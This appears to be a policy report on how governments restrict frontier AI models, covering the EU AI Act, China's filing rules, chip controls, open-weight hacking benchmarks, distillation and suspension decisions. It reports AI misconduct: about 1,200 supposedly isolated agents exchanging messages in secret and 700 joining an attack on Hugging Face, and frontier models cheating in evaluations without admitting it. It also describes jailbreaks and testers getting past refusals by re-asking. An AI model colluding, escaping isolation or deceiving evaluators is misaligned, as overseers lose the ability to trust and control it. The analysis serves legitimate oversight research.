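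A ban on government devices is easy to impose because the government controls its own computers and does not need the developer's cooperation. It is also harder to evade, since an agency can see what its staff install. It protects information that officials might otherwise type into the chatbot, such as a draft budget or the details of a citizen's tax dispute.

Australia's ban on DeepSeek in its federal public service gave the government little leverage over the company. The service employs less than 1% of the population and the chatbot was free, so DeepSeek had little to gain by changing its product for these users. It probably could not have removed the main objection anyway, which was that Chinese law can require a company to hand over data.

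### The European Union's powers over models

The bans described so far targeted services, but the EU's AI Act also regulates the general-purpose models behind them. Since August 2025, developers have had to document these models and publish a summary of their training data. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

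The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. Its powers become more intrusive step by step.

| Power | What the Commission can do | What has to come first |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documents and test results | A written request that gives the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model through an API or other technical means, including its source code, if necessary with outside experts | Consultation with the board of member states, and either inadequate information from the developer or a systemic risk to investigate |
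| Measures (Article 93) | Require the developer to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | For risk reduction, an evaluation that raised a "serious and substantiated concern"; normally at least 10 working days for the developer to respond |

Before each step, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk during talks about measures, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses a request up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the limit would be €1.5 billion.

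Oddly, the Act requires a serious and substantiated concern before the Commission can demand that a developer reduce a model's risks, but not before it can demand withdrawal, which is the harsher measure. Withdrawal need only be "necessary and appropriate". A developer would surely argue in court that the Commission can't remove a model from sale on weaker evidence than it needs to demand risk reduction. The courts would probably be sympathetic, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

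The Act allowed the Commission to start using these powers on August 2, 2026, and that date appears to have held. A reform the Commission proposed in November 2025 delayed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, but not the powers over general-purpose models. DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2026) describes the May 2026 political deal on that reform as mainly affecting industrial AI and products that already had their own safety rules. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

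The Commission is not known to have restricted or withdrawn any model under the Act. It may have sent requests for information, which need not be public. Its power to order a withdrawal is unusual, since Perez found binding rules on stopping AI in only seven of the forty instruments he surveyed. But the procedure suits a risk that builds over months. In an emergency, the Commission can shorten the developer's time to respond, but it would still have to gather enough evidence to defend its decision. A national privacy regulator might well act faster on a sudden problem. The Garante acted ten days after the ChatGPT fault.

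The Act also has a gap before release, because its duties depend mainly on a developer placing a model on the European market. The Commission therefore has very little legal basis to act against a company that uses a dangerous model only inside its American offices.

### China's filing system

China started regulating chatbots earlier, with Interim Measures for generative AI that took effect on August 15, 2023. Under Article 17, the provider of a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before the public can use the service. In practice, this covers almost any general chatbot. Baidu released its chatbot, Ernie Bot, 16 days after the rules took effect.

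In China, the developer prepares most of the evidence for a model's approval. Under the technical standard that officials use, it writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from undermining state power to discrimination and copyright infringement. At least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The developer submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which passes them to the national office. A company that builds an app on someone else's approved model usually goes through a simpler registration.

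Hogue-Spears (2026), in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*, counts 346 services that had filed by April 2025. By the end of that year, the total was more than 700. A company can't lawfully launch until the regulator accepts its filing, so the process works more like a licence than a notification.

Hogue-Spears argues that China's requirements are intrusive but public, so companies can plan for them, unlike Washington's private requests. This criticism of the American system is fair, but China's published pass mark still leaves officials discretion, because they interpret politically sensitive answers and can keep asking for changes.

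The assessment mostly tests what a chatbot says. A model could refuse every forbidden question about Chinese politics and still be very good at breaking into computers. Hogue-Spears expects China to add tests of hacking ability and autonomy when a Chinese developer builds a model like Mythos, and says it could do so by writing new standards within the existing system. That seems plausible because the hardest administrative work is done, but testing for dangerous abilities takes different expertise from checking 2,000 answers for banned content.

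The filing rules also don't cover research or tools that a company uses internally, so they would not have applied to an accident like the Hugging Face break-in. And because they apply to services for the public in China, they do not by themselves stop a developer from publishing a model's weights for foreigners to download.

### Beijing's hold on its own developers

China also has export controls, and in 2026 it began considering whether to use them on AI models. Hogue-Spears writes that the Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai that summer to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including some they had not yet released. China has not publicly announced a general ban on publishing weights since then. It had already applied export law to algorithms in 2020, when it added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted technologies, which gave it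 a say over any sale of TikTok.

In April 2026, China's economic planning agency ordered Meta to undo its completed purchase of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, for about $2 billion. Manus was founded by Chinese entrepreneurs and had moved its headquarters to Singapore the year before, but the move did not put it beyond Beijing's control. A founder who has family, colleagues or another business in China has strong reasons to obey.

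Chinese developers have won users around the world, particularly in poorer countries, by releasing open models. If Beijing restricted weights, a company in Nairobi that could no longer download the newest Chinese model might pay for an American one. Beijing therefore has a strong commercial reason to allow the release of most models and hold back only those it considers militarily useful.

### What market size, staff and servers add

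A large market gives a government leverage only if the developer earns, or hopes to earn, a lot there. Indonesia has more than 280 million people, but many of them use chatbots for free. Italy is much smaller, yet OpenAI had good reason to settle quickly in 2023 because the same privacy law applied across the EU, and Spain and France opened investigations that spring. DeepSeek had far less to lose in Italy, since its app was free and anyone could download its weights, so it could deny that European law applied.

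A developer can also stay out of a market until the terms are clear. Bertomeu and colleagues note that Google did not launch its Bard chatbot in the EU until July 13, 2023, months after its release in the United States. The option to wait limits what even the EU can demand, because a developer will delay or skip a European release if complying with the rules costs more than European sales are worth.

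Local staff and property make it harder for a company to ignore an order. In August 2024 X closed its office in Brazil, saying that a judge had threatened to arrest its legal representative there. The judge then blocked X across the country and froze local bank accounts belonging to X and to Starlink, another of Elon Musk's companies. He lifted the block more than five weeks later, after X had appointed a new representative and paid its fines. The AI Act relies on local presence in a milder way, by requiring most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU.

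Ireland has benefited most from local offices, because so many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, the Irish regulator got Meta to pause AI training on Europeans' public posts in June 2024. Meta resumed nearly a year later with clearer notices and a better way to object. In August 2024 the regulator went to the Irish High Court to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' posts, and X agreed to stop permanently. These cases changed what went into a model, which none of the national bans did. But an Irish office can also take a case away from other countries' regulators, as it did with Italy's fine.

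Local servers mainly help a country control data. If DeepSeek had kept Korean users' prompts in Seoul, inspectors could have checked that it had deleted them. Local servers give a country much less control over the model, because the developer can usually stop the service from abroad. They also don't protect a country from the developer's own government. When allied countries lost Fable 5 in June 2026, a data centre in Frankfurt would not have preserved their access, because the US order covered foreign users wherever the model ran. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access with the producing countries. These would have to bind the US government as well as the company, and Washington has little reason to give up a power it has only just started to use.

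## What a restriction achieves when rival models are available

When Anthropic took Fable 5 offline in June 2026, its users could switch to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same day or download a Chinese open-weight model that no American official could withdraw. A restriction loses its effect when users or rivals get the same capability elsewhere, a problem known as leakage. A restriction therefore protects people only against what the restricted model can do and the available substitutes cannot, and only until the substitutes catch up.

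How much a restriction limits access depends on the capability. The technique in the Amazon report remained fully available from the first day, because eight other models could write the same proof of concept. Far fewer models could carry out a long attack from start to finish, and no open-weight model did so reliably.

When a restriction leads users to switch to a rival model, Washington can restrict that model more easily if its developer is American. It asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 about two weeks after it stopped Fable 5. It had no comparable leverage over Moonshot AI or Z.ai, the Beijing companies behind some of the strongest open-weight models.

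### How close Kimi K3 came

Moonshot presented Kimi K3 on July 16, sixteen days after Lutnick lifted the controls on Fable 5, and later published the model's weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed. Before the weights came out, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested the model's hacking abilities. Their joint assessment, published on July 23, is based on two tests.

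ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working attack. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Models earn points for crashing the program, then for reading and changing memory they should not reach, and finally for arbitrary code execution, which means running the attacker's own instructions on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, scored 24%. But Kimi K3 earned all its points in the earlier stages and never achieved code execution, while the most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

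The other test, called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack across about 20 machines on a company's network. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven.

The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison shows what those models could do for someone who got past the filters. A criminal with an ordinary account would face those filters, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Kimi K3 may therefore already have been more useful to such a criminal.

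The samples are also small. Zero successes in 41 tasks is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%, which might be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. The simulated network is also easier to attack than a real one, because the model starts inside it, nobody defends it, alarms have no consequences, and the designers made sure that a way through exists. Kimi K3's one complete run is good evidence that it can attack a small, poorly defended company without help, but much weaker evidence that it can do the same to a bank with a working security team.

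### Newer measurements of the gap

The gap can also be measured in time, by finding the earliest closed model that performed as well as a given open one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* does this for hacking and puts GLM-5.2 four months behind on 70 short tasks and nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI measured a wider range of abilities and put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind.

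By October, half a year after officials first worried about Anthropic's Mythos Preview, no open-weight model had matched it on an index of cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, compared with 165 for Mythos Preview, introduced in April, and 171 for the leading closed models. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

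Open models are closer to closed ones in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between an open model's release and that of the first public closed model with an equal or better score on a broad index. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on November 4.

| Open-weight model | What the testers measured | Gap to closed models | Source |
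|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Broad set of abilities | About 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking tests | 6–7 months | Mantell and Stewart |
| Kimi K3 | General ability | 95 days | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 64 days at release | Raschka |

All these figures are measured from a closed model's release. Developers have usually had the model for some time before that, so officials who act before launch have a little more time than the table suggests.

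The 18-day suspension of Fable 5 was far shorter than any of these gaps, so Chinese developers catching up was not why the order failed. A permanent ban could have kept Fable 5's general level of ability scarce for about five months at most, though its hacking abilities would probably have stayed scarce for longer. By Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro had a higher general score than Fable 5 when it came out, 148 days after Fable 5's launch. Amazon, whose researchers had raised the alarm in June, published an open-weight model on December 1 that matched Fable 5's score.

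Averages can hide particular tasks on which a restriction is less effective, though. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to study Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Such fixes show attackers where the flaws are. GLM-5.3 turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim. Exploiting a published fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw, but Firefox is real, widely used software.

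Open-weight models came first in one recent test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the Israeli company A Security planted flaws in web applications and had seven models look for them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, at $0.81 per confirmed finding. The closed models, from Google, OpenAI and xAI, found fewer flaws and cost between $9.54 and $31.85 per confirmed finding. The test included no Anthropic models, so it doesn't show how the Chinese models compare with them.

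Low prices partly make up for rival models' lower ability. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus. Repeated attempts help when success depends partly on luck, but not when the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

### Substitutes with weaker safeguards

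If people who lose access to a closed model switch to an open one, they may face fewer safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes tests by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task in AISI's tests, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

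Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues more generally that if a government restricts access without offering a supervised alternative, demand moves to informal channels and foreign providers, where officials can see less of it. His evidence includes a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey concerns office rules, which people break at little risk, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Gomes proposes building safeguards into chips instead, for example by having them check and report what they are running, but this would not affect chips already in use.

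Defenders move to open models too. When OpenAI's escaped models attacked Hugging Face in July, the American company asked closed frontier models for help, but their guardrails blocked the requests. It then used a GLM model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*.

### What the June order changed abroad

In response to the June order, Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller states to run models on their own machines, keep open-weight models in reserve and share computing power with neighbours.

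Many governments had started building their own AI capacity before the order. The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres in February 2025, and South Korea chose five teams to build national models that August. The order gave supporters of such programmes a better argument.

The same goes for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. Freedom from US control is a selling point for an open-weight Chinese model when customers have just lost an American one. The order may have helped Z.ai find users, but the company must have begun training the model well before Lutnick sent his letter.

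Usage figures are the most tempting evidence that the order drove customers to China. OpenRouter is a marketplace through which companies reach many developers' models. Chinese models' share of the text that businesses processed there rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. @IT takes these figures from the research firm RedMonk, which in turn cites the Swiss Institute of Artificial Intelligence. The second figure comes from just after the suspension, but the rise took about 18 months:

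(63 − 4.5) ÷ 18 ≈ 3.3 percentage points a month

At that pace, Chinese models would have gained about two points during the 18-day suspension even without the order. The order may have added to this, but two figures a year and a half apart aren't enough to tell. Price probably explains at least part of the rise, since some Chinese models were already much cheaper before the order. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was available by April, and $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. OpenRouter's figures probably overstate the Chinese share of the whole market, because many large companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider.

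In late July, within a week of Kimi K3's launch, the White House hinted that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, published a letter against restrictions on open models, and 235 companies, including Google and OpenAI, had signed it by the end of that week. A ban would have raised costs for American start-ups while leaving the models available to everyone else, including attackers.

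### Chip bans and their reversals

The United States can also try to slow rival developers by restricting the chips they need. It has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia privately that the H20 needed a licence too, much as Lutnick later told Anthropic about Fable 5, and Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion. In July, after Huang lobbied against the restriction, the government said it would grant the licences. But China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in the H20, and officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying it.

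Trump went further in December 2025 and agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a considerably stronger chip. According to Baker McKenzie, a January 2026 rule had Commerce review such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that shipments to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia sold to U.S. customers, that a U.S. laboratory had to test the chips, and that a 25% tariff applied when they passed through the United States. The rule, published by BIS, also required applicants to name any remote users with a parent company in China, Russia or several other countries.

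In July 2026, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). Beijing began admitting some in August but required companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By November, about 600,000 were in Hong Kong, while several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

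Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200 and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the company gave no reason. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* links the halt to Beijing's import limits, which are meant to reduce dependence on American technology.

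Washington could keep the chips out of China by itself, but it needed Beijing's cooperation to get them in. That also weakens the licences as a bargaining tool, because Beijing will not give up much for chips it is already turning away.

### Whether the controls slowed China

Chinese developers found other ways to use the restricted chips. Some rented them in foreign data centres, which was often legal. Others may have bought Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia after the Trump administration stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, according to a Reuters report described by Quartz (2026). Smugglers also supplied chips. Gomes cites an American prosecution of a network that moved at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips in about eight months.

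Under a Commerce rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, a foreign data centre needs a licence to supply a Chinese company with computing power above the equivalent of roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, gives the first signs of the rule's effect. A person who knows Moonshot's operations said the usual six months between its major models could stretch to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power, because China did not have enough to replace it. Another source said the rule could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which had been planned for November, into 2027.

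Chinese chips are still much weaker than Nvidia's. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin can perform 35 to 50 quadrillion, depending on the task. Huawei would have to make roughly 18 to 25 chips for a Chinese developer to match one Rubin on this measure.

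One argument against the controls is that after more than three years, Chinese developers were only months behind, and the gap on AISI's hacking tests had narrowed. In January 2025, DeepSeek had released R1, which it presented as a rival to the leading American models. Scarcity can also push engineers to use resources more efficiently. Z.ai says its GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, performs like models three or four times its size.

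Neither side can observe how China would have done with unlimited Nvidia chips. Until November 2026 the controls were so leaky that the narrow gap is weak evidence of what tight controls would do. The controls probably did slow Chinese developers, who would have had little reason to pay for smuggled chips and foreign data centres if they had enough chips at home. The evidence on the new rule is thin, because it consists mostly of forecasts by anonymous people, and a company that is running late has reason to blame Washington.

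The effect may also reverse over time. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that he expects the gap to widen in the near term, but that moving to domestic chips could eventually make China's AI industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge, called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs.

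### Distillation

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, gives a rival developer some of the benefit of American chips without access to them. It does not replace pre-training, but it can save the developer much of the work of producing good answers for post-training. Answers that include step-by-step reasoning are especially valuable because the student model can learn the method as well as the result.

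Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had found nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation, and blamed Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and credits its own changes to the model's architecture. Both explanations could be partly true, since a developer can improve a model's architecture and also train it on a rival's outputs.

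Stopping distillation seems to slow Chinese developers, at least for a while. One Reuters source said that American safeguards had delayed GLM-5.5, and another said that they had slowed Moonshot. Chan expects these measures to affect Chinese developers sooner than the chip rules, because post-training improves the smaller releases between flagships, while a chip shortage delays the next flagship. Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap could grow to nine months if distillation becomes much harder.

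But this restriction can also be evaded. As Claude and OpenAI's models became harder to copy, Moonshot reportedly began distilling models from Google and Meta. One developer's defences therefore achieve little unless its competitors' are equally good. A company that wants as many customers as possible also has limited reason to question each customer closely.

Releasing a model can also help rivals catch up, because they can train their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at writing exploits. If Moonshot did train it on answers from American models, those models' classifiers would have withheld the answers about exploits. This is speculative, but safeguards and staged release may slow rivals by limiting the answers they can train on, a benefit that a count of blocked attacks would miss.

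The size of the American lead limits how long the United States can hold back its own models without falling behind. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Qian, quotes an essay in which Amodei argues that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. She suspects that the implicit answer is always "larger". If so, stronger controls on China would never make Washington comfortable with restraint at home.

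### The closing window

Barnett asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they later decide they must. He imagines a ban on training runs above a set number of computing operations. To enforce it, governments would gather large groups of chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that makes smaller runs more powerful. The ban would work only as long as a dangerous model needed more computation than the limit allowed.

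Better algorithms steadily reduce that amount. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would need, a year from now:

10²⁶ ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations at the slow end

10²⁶ ÷ 60 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations at the fast end

If training efficiency improves 3-fold a year, the compute needed to match a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations would fall below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ in about 25 months. At 60-fold a year, it would take less than seven months.

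Suppose a Chinese company rents just under the November chip rule's limit of 750 H100s, and each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its maximum. Together, the chips would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second.

| Algorithmic progress after one year | Operations needed | Time on 750 chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | About 10½ years |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | About 3½ years |
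| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | About 9 weeks |

At the slow end of Barnett's range, the rule would still block such a run a year from now, while at the fast end the company could finish it in just over two months without a licence. The range covers both a rule that lasts several years and one that is obsolete within a year. A company might also spread one training run across several data centres that each stay under the limit. Barnett counts progress in this kind of distributed training as a separate threat to the rule.

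Other changes would be hard to undo. Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make researchers forget a better method, and says the same of releasing a dangerous model. He argues that governments should act before they are sure they need to, because nobody knows where the point of no return lies.

One reply is that better algorithms also help the leading developers, who use the savings to train even more capable models. The newest capabilities still need tens of thousands of chips in data centres that are hard to hide. Barnett himself notes that a relatively small number of large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. On this view, a government can always find the few companies at the frontier and loses control only over abilities that defenders have already had time to prepare for.

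The reply is right about the frontier, but it depends on defenders using the time before open-weight models catch up. If a model like Mythos can break into a hospital's network, it matters little to the hospital that better models exist by the time criminals can run one that capable. Open-weight models trail by six to seven months in hacking, which is long enough for a browser maker to repair its product but far too short for organisations that need years to replace their equipment.

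Barnett's recommendations are also in tension with current American policy. He would keep chips in large data centres and let people rent them remotely, because governments can monitor such centres. The November rule discourages Chinese companies from renting there and gives them more reason to train on Huawei chips inside China, where American officials can't inspect them. He also wants chip production to stay with a few producers, but the rule gives China more reason to build a second supply chain that Washington could not shut off. The rule may still be worthwhile if it delays Chinese models by the six months or more that Moonshot reportedly fears.

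## Deciding when to stop a model and when to restore it

Barnett wants governments to act before they are sure they need to, so officials who follow that advice will sometimes stop a model that was safe to use. This takes tools away from programmers, hospitals and the people who repair software flaws. But releasing a dangerous model may do harm that nobody can undo, such as the theft of a million medical records. Officials have to choose between these risks with partial evidence, often within days.

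Whether a government can reverse its decision also matters. It can lift a suspension a week later if the danger turns out to be small, but it cannot recall a model once the weights have been released.

### How large the danger has to be

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what a suspension must achieve to be worthwhile. Suppose officials receive 2,000 reports of jailbreaks, and 5% of them describe severe jailbreaks, which attackers could use to do serious damage. Reviewers correctly flag 90% of these severe reports and wrongly flag 20% of the rest.

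| | Reports | Flagged by reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 100 | 90 |
| Minor | 1,900 | 380 |
| Total | 2,000 | 470 |

90 ÷ 470 ≈ 19%

The reviewers catch nine severe jailbreaks out of ten, yet about four flags in five are false alarms, because minor jailbreaks are so much more common. If officials suspended the model after every flag, they would pay for 470 suspensions to deal with 90 severe jailbreaks. The policy is worthwhile only if a suspension averts harm of more than about 5.2 times its own cost in each severe case:

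470 ÷ 90 ≈ 5.2

If attackers would cause half of that harm anyway by switching to a rival model, the harm in a severe case has to exceed 10.4 times the cost.

A small chance of disaster can change the answer. Let one suspension cost 1 unit, and let a typical severe jailbreak do 3 units of harm, which is too little to justify suspending the model. Now suppose that one severe jailbreak in 200 leads to a disaster worth 1,000 units, such as a long failure of a country's payment system. The average harm becomes:

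(199 × 3 + 1,000) ÷ 200 ≈ 8

Suspension is now worthwhile if attackers have no substitute, since the average harm of 8 is more than 5.2, but not if half the harm would happen anyway. If one severe jailbreak in 100 leads to the disaster, the average rises to about 13 and suspension is worthwhile in both cases. Nobody has the data to tell one in 100 from one in 200, so an official who worries about the worst case and a developer who looks at the typical one can disagree without either reasoning incorrectly.

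A quick second test may help more than an argument about disasters. Suppose officials suspend the model for three days after a flag, while another team repeats the review with the same accuracy. They extend the suspension to 18 days only if that team flags the report too. It would flag 81 of the 90 severe reports and 76 of the 380 minor ones. If the cost of a suspension grows evenly with time, this policy costs less than half as much as suspending the model for 18 days after every flag:

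(470 × 3 + 157 × 15) ÷ (470 × 18) ≈ 0.45

Officials would miss nine additional severe jailbreaks, but the harm in a severe case would have to be only about 2.6 times the cost of a full suspension to justify one. This works only if the two teams make different mistakes. If both rely on the same material from the developer, they will tend to be wrong about the same reports.

### Scoring a jailbreak

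In June, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Anthropic observed that developers had no agreed way to decide which findings were most urgent, and that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. The scale, proposed on June 30, scores each jailbreak on four criteria and could make such reviews more consistent.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
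|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker or widely available tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works for a narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely known online |

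Capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker gets, while ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how soon the jailbreak could cause harm. The Amazon technique would score low on breadth, and low on capability gain because eight other models produced the same proof of concept. It would probably score fairly low on ease of weaponization too, since the researchers needed several manual steps. Discoverability is harder to judge. The report was private, but many programmers might think of asking a model to repair code.

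The proposal does not explain how to combine the scores. A universal jailbreak that works on the first try but is known to only one careful researcher would look very serious if reviewers added the scores, but could look harmless if they multiplied them, because its discoverability is low. Adding seems safer because jailbreak techniques leak.

None of the criteria covers the government's main worry in June, that someone might extend a narrow jailbreak. Breadth measures what a technique does now. Reviewers could also give experts a fixed amount of time to try to widen the technique, then score what they achieve.

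The scale also leaves unclear how developers and governments should respond to a score. Anthropic promised to start preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. But Anthropic did not say what score should lead a developer to withdraw a model or a government to step in.

### Relying on the developer's evidence

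Whatever scale officials use, much of their evidence comes from the company whose model they may stop. Perez points out that the developer usually knows a model's abilities first and most fully, designs the tests and interprets the results, even though it has a financial interest in keeping the model on sale. Airlines also depend on manufacturers, but they employ engineers who understand aircraft, and independent investigators examine crashes. A bank that uses a frontier model can't inspect it, and regulators are only beginning to learn how to.

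The first account of an incident can also be badly incomplete. According to Perez, the initial account of the Hugging Face break-in described a single system that went astray while pursuing its test objective. Five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the incident, a technical report by the company and an independent investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research described about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a message board of their own, and 700 of them joined the attack. An official who had relied on the first account would have misjudged the number of agents and their ability to work together.

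Developers also rate the danger of their own models. In August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that its models would go off the rails from "very low" to "low", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Officials deciding about later models need to know the reason for such a rating, because safeguards that work on one model may also work on its successor, while a model that is safe because it can't do much damage may be followed by one that can.

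The models can mislead evaluators too. Perez cites a July 2026 finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that every frontier model it tested tried to cheat in evaluations and none reliably admitted it. Anthropic's safety policy warns that AI may eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments and be able to obscure the evidence. The policy responds with "very high evidentiary standards", which Perez considers a poor defence against a system that can tamper with evidence.

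Perez would give outside evaluators a legal right to inspect models and challenge a developer's findings. He would also make better use of what customers notice. Under the EU's AI Act, a hospital that discovers a serious incident with a high-risk system must tell the provider before it tells the regulator. Perez would have the hospital tell both at once, which would add very little work.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

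Perez also studied past cases in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classify 1,400 incidents under instructions he had fixed beforehand. The models recorded what, if anything, had stopped each system and whether stopping it would have been feasible. He resolved disagreements by rules he had registered in advance and decided some of the hardest cases himself.

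He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213. In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, 76 were decisions by private companies, 58 were orders by government bodies and 41 were court orders. Platforms or cloud providers cut off the system in 34 cases, and an automatic technical cutoff worked in only 32.

In 632 of the incidents without a stop, Perez judged that a stop was possible but that either the legal authority (506 cases) or the technology (126) was missing. Technology was the more common gap in cases of physical harm (51 technical gaps and 13 legal ones) and in cases where systems acted over several steps with little supervision (30 technical and 5 legal). A new legal power would therefore do little about such systems unless someone also built a way to stop them.

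The 80% figure is more reliable than the reasons behind it. The two models agreed in 80% of incidents about what had stopped a system, but in only 60% about feasibility. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed five. The large number of legal gaps also depends on his decision to count harm from deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem.

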